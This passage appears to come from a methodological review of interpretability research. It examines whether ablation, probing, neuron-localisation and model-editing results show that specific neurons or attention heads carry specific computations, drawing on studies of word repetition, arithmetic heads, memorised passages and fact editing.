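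However, Bullinaria also reports that global damage to a fully distributed network produced a strong double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones. These words differ in frequency and regularity, which both affect how well a network learns them. His reply therefore does not support the general rule that a double dissociation implies modules. Chater concludes that researchers must judge each case on its merits, alongside other evidence. He adds that even a single dissociation can challenge a theory. For example, some network models of reading struggle to explain patients who lose the ability to read made-up words but can still read real ones.

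A double dissociation that holds along both rows and columns is good evidence that two ablation masks contribute differently to two tasks, but much weaker evidence that either mask is dedicated to its task.

### A recent network with only a single dissociation

In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a double dissociation in a network that repeats words sound by sound. According to a common theory, people repeat familiar words from memory and new words by rule. Dager and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 30,000 English words and tested it on 800 real and 400 made-up words. The intact network repeated all the real words and 97.25% of the made-up ones.

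They then zeroed the units of its recurrent layer one at a time, producing 128 damaged networks. Most made errors on fewer than 20% of the words. The damaged networks made similar numbers of errors on real and made-up words, or somewhat more on made-up words, but none showed the opposite pattern. We would expect this if made-up words were harder, and they were already slightly harder for the intact network. Dager and colleagues note that the result does not exclude two routes. Removing one unit at a time could also miss routes that each depend on many units.

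Unit 49 shows why the third premise needs its own test. Removing this unit raised the error rate to as much as 80% on both kinds of word. The network began to stop too early, which caused the most errors on long words. An experimenter who compared only long and short words might have concluded that the unit was specialised for long words, when removing it had damaged the network's control of when to stop.

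### Selective heads that did not transfer the computation

In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Philip Quirke tested the third premise directly for attention heads. He screened three language models with seven or eight billion parameters on six families of prompts: arithmetic, comparisons, digit properties, dates, clock times and factual recall. For each of the 18 model-task combinations, he ablated the five heads with the largest gap between target damage and the worst control damage.

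Quirke classes 13 of the 18 masks as cleanly selective, two as selective with broader side effects, and three as not selective. One of those three, Mistral's arithmetic mask, raised loss by 0.951 nats on arithmetic and 0.953 on its worst control. The labels do not consistently follow the ratio of target damage to control damage. Llama's mask for clock times is classed as clean, with loss increases of 0.763 on the target and 0.454 on the control, while Mistral's mask for digits is classed as broad, with increases of 0.543 and 0.240. Of the 16 masks with published figures, 12 would pass Mechanistic Validity's threshold of twice as much damage to the target as to the control.

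He then applied three further tests to selected heads:

- Decodability: whether a simple classifier can tell from the heads' output what kind of task the prompt contains.
- Repair: whether restoring a head's normal output, either while the model reads the prompt or while it produces the answer, undoes the damage.
- Transfer: whether moving a head's output from a prompt that requires one operation into a prompt that requires another changes the answer to match the first operation.

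The classifiers identified the task 76% to 93% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the model uses the information they detected. In image networks, Hayne and colleagues found that a probe could recognise a class from units that responded much more strongly to other classes, even though deleting those units did not affect how well the network identified that class.

Time arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B gives the clearest comparison of the tests. The task is to give the time some hours before or after a given time. Ablating the five heads did 1.875 nats of damage on these prompts and at most 0.486 on any control. Restoring the top-ranked head's output at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from ablating that head, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired only 6%. The model therefore depended on this head while processing the question, which would fit a head that registers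 whether to add or subtract.

Moving the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209 nats. But in a control transfer between prompts that required the same operation, the rise was 1.338. Impossible answers also became more likely. The head seems to have carried general information about the source prompt, not an instruction to add. (The transfer figures are for the top head alone, while the damage of 1.875 nats is for all five.)

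Qwen's arithmetic mask failed differently. Restoring its main head at the answer positions repaired all the damage, but restoring it at the prompt positions repaired only 2%. The head therefore probably supports the final answer and does not select the operation. The mask also looked selective only when measured by log-probability, which it lowered by 0.364 nats on arithmetic and by at most 0.051 on any control. When Quirke counted exact answers, accuracy fell by 9.2 points on arithmetic and by 10.0 on the worst control.

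Quirke ran the full transfer test for roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, and no head clearly transferred its operation. This is evidence against the strong claim that a head carries a portable instruction. A head that fails the test could still take part in a computation such as subtraction.

The transfer test might also miss instructions that are present. Quirke took a signal already known to carry a task and added it to prompts that left the task open, which raised success from 27% to 80%. The same signal had no effect on prompts that explicitly requested the opposite task, and the transfer test is closer to this second case. A similar intervention did override the requested operation in a small transformer he trained on addition and subtraction, but only one of three training runs had formed a compact signal that he could move.

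### Precision and recall over the components

The fourth premise concerns the contents of the mask, which damage measures only indirectly. If the right components are known, one can calculate the ordinary classifier scores:

component precision = correct components in the mask / all components in the mask

component recall = correct components in the mask / all correct components

Suppose 100 neurons compute a task and a mask of 200 neurons includes 60 of them, so component recall is 0.60 and component precision is 0.30. Target damage (T) could still be 0.90 if the task fails without those 60, and collateral damage (C) could be zero if the other 140 neurons are idle. A mask with perfect component precision and recall could still have a low T if other components compensate. T and damage share are therefore only analogous to recall and precision, and neither can be converted into the corresponding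 component-level score.

Nobody knows the full list of correct components in a trained language model. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) therefore trained new information into neurons they had chosen. They used 156 sentences defining things that became known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they randomly chose 1% or 0.1% of the MLP weight vectors, each of which belongs to one neuron, and trained only those until the model had memorised the sentence. They then checked how many of the chosen neurons each search method found.

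Chang and colleagues report recall, but precision follows from it:

component precision = component recall × (share of neurons planted / share selected)

In Pythia-6.9B, with 1% of neurons planted, the Hard Concrete method found 36.8% of the planted neurons when it selected 1% of all neurons and 76.4% when it selected 5%. Its precision was therefore about 37% in the first case and 15% in the second, compared with 1% in both cases for random selection.

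Their second test uses passages that the models had memorised during ordinary training. The researchers zeroed the neurons selected for one passage and measured the accuracy lost on that passage (T) and on the other memorised passages (C). Accuracy was close to 100% beforehand, so each loss in percentage points is close to the loss as a share of baseline accuracy. They left out the bottom layer because removing neurons there harmed every passage.

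The table combines results from the two tests for Pythia-2.8B, with 0.1% of neurons planted in the first test and 0.1% selected in both. Hard Concrete and Slimming train a mask over all neurons together. Integrated Gradients adds up each neuron's influence as its activity rises from zero, Zero-out removes neurons one at a time, and Activations ranks them by the size of their contribution.

| Method | Component recall | T | C | T − C | Damage share |
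|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 0.49 | 0.290 | 0.037 | 0.253 | 0.89 |
| Slimming | 0.48 | 0.174 | 0.033 | 0.141 | 0.84 |
| Activations | 0.22 | 0.130 | 0.031 | 0.099 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.167 | 0.009 | 0.158 | 0.95 |
| Zero-out | 0.17 | 0.148 | 0.011 | 0.137 | 0.93 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the two tests rank the methods consistently, but the agreement clearly depends on which damage score one uses. Across these five methods, the rank correlation with component recall is 0.7 for T, 0.5 for T − C and −0.5 for damage share, though five methods are too few for a precise estimate. The two methods that train a mask lead on both recall and target damage. However, Activations found more of the planted neurons than Integrated Gradients but did less target damage. The method whose mask did the most selective damage missed 82% of the planted neurons.

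Some of the disagreement may come from the networks rather than the search methods. Deleting one memorised address with Hard Concrete also damaged other addresses, and something similar happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. If the model stores related passages in shared neurons, even removing exactly the right neurons could damage other passages. The memories also seem to be spread over many layers. In GPT2-XL, removing neurons across the network erased a passage more effectively than removing the same number from any single layer except the first. Removing them from the first layer also badly damaged other passages.

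The planted answer is also imperfect, because some of the trained weights may contribute nothing to the memory. A method that correctly ignores these weights still loses recall. Planting the memory in fewer neurons makes this less likely. Recall was higher with 0.1% of neurons than with 1%, even though random selection did ten times worse with 0.1%.

Another approach is to build a model with a known circuit, for example by translating a short program directly into a transformer's weights. Researchers can then count both missed and wrongly included components. But such circuits may be much tidier than those that ordinary training produces. Training a small model on a known task is more realistic, but it does not reveal the right components. For example, in Quirke's three training runs, the model always learned the task perfectly but formed the compact signal only once.

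### Localisation and editing

Researchers have also tried to confirm where a behaviour resides by editing components, and have taken the intended change in behaviour as evidence that it resides there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that scrambles the subject of the prompt, restores some of the original activations and measures how far the right answer recovers. They then used ROME to insert a false fact at different layers.

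At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, stronger tracing results went with slightly less successful edits (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last, and this lack of variation could be one reason tracing added so little. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact. Across these experiments, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

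"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that many layers could store a fact but only some do, which would let an edit at one layer override information from another. On this view, tracing shows where the model carries the fact, and editing shows where an experimenter can change it. The weak correlation between tracing results and editing success would then not be evidence that tracing found the wrong place.

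More recently, in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) showed that a successful edit can be misleading about where a computation sits. They used probes to find 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads that seemed to represent truthfulness. With a standard edit, editing these heads improved the model's answers far more than editing random heads did (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did just as well, and both sets came close to the result of retraining the model without restricting the edit to chosen heads. Editing just one head matched that result for 5 of 24 random heads, none of which had scored well on the probes.

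An edit can add new information, so it may succeed at a place the model never used for the behaviour. Chang and colleagues argue that zeroing is a stricter test because it can only remove what a neuron contributes. Deleting a memorised passage without harming others is therefore better evidence of location than rewriting it, although the zeroed neurons may still be only part of what the model uses.
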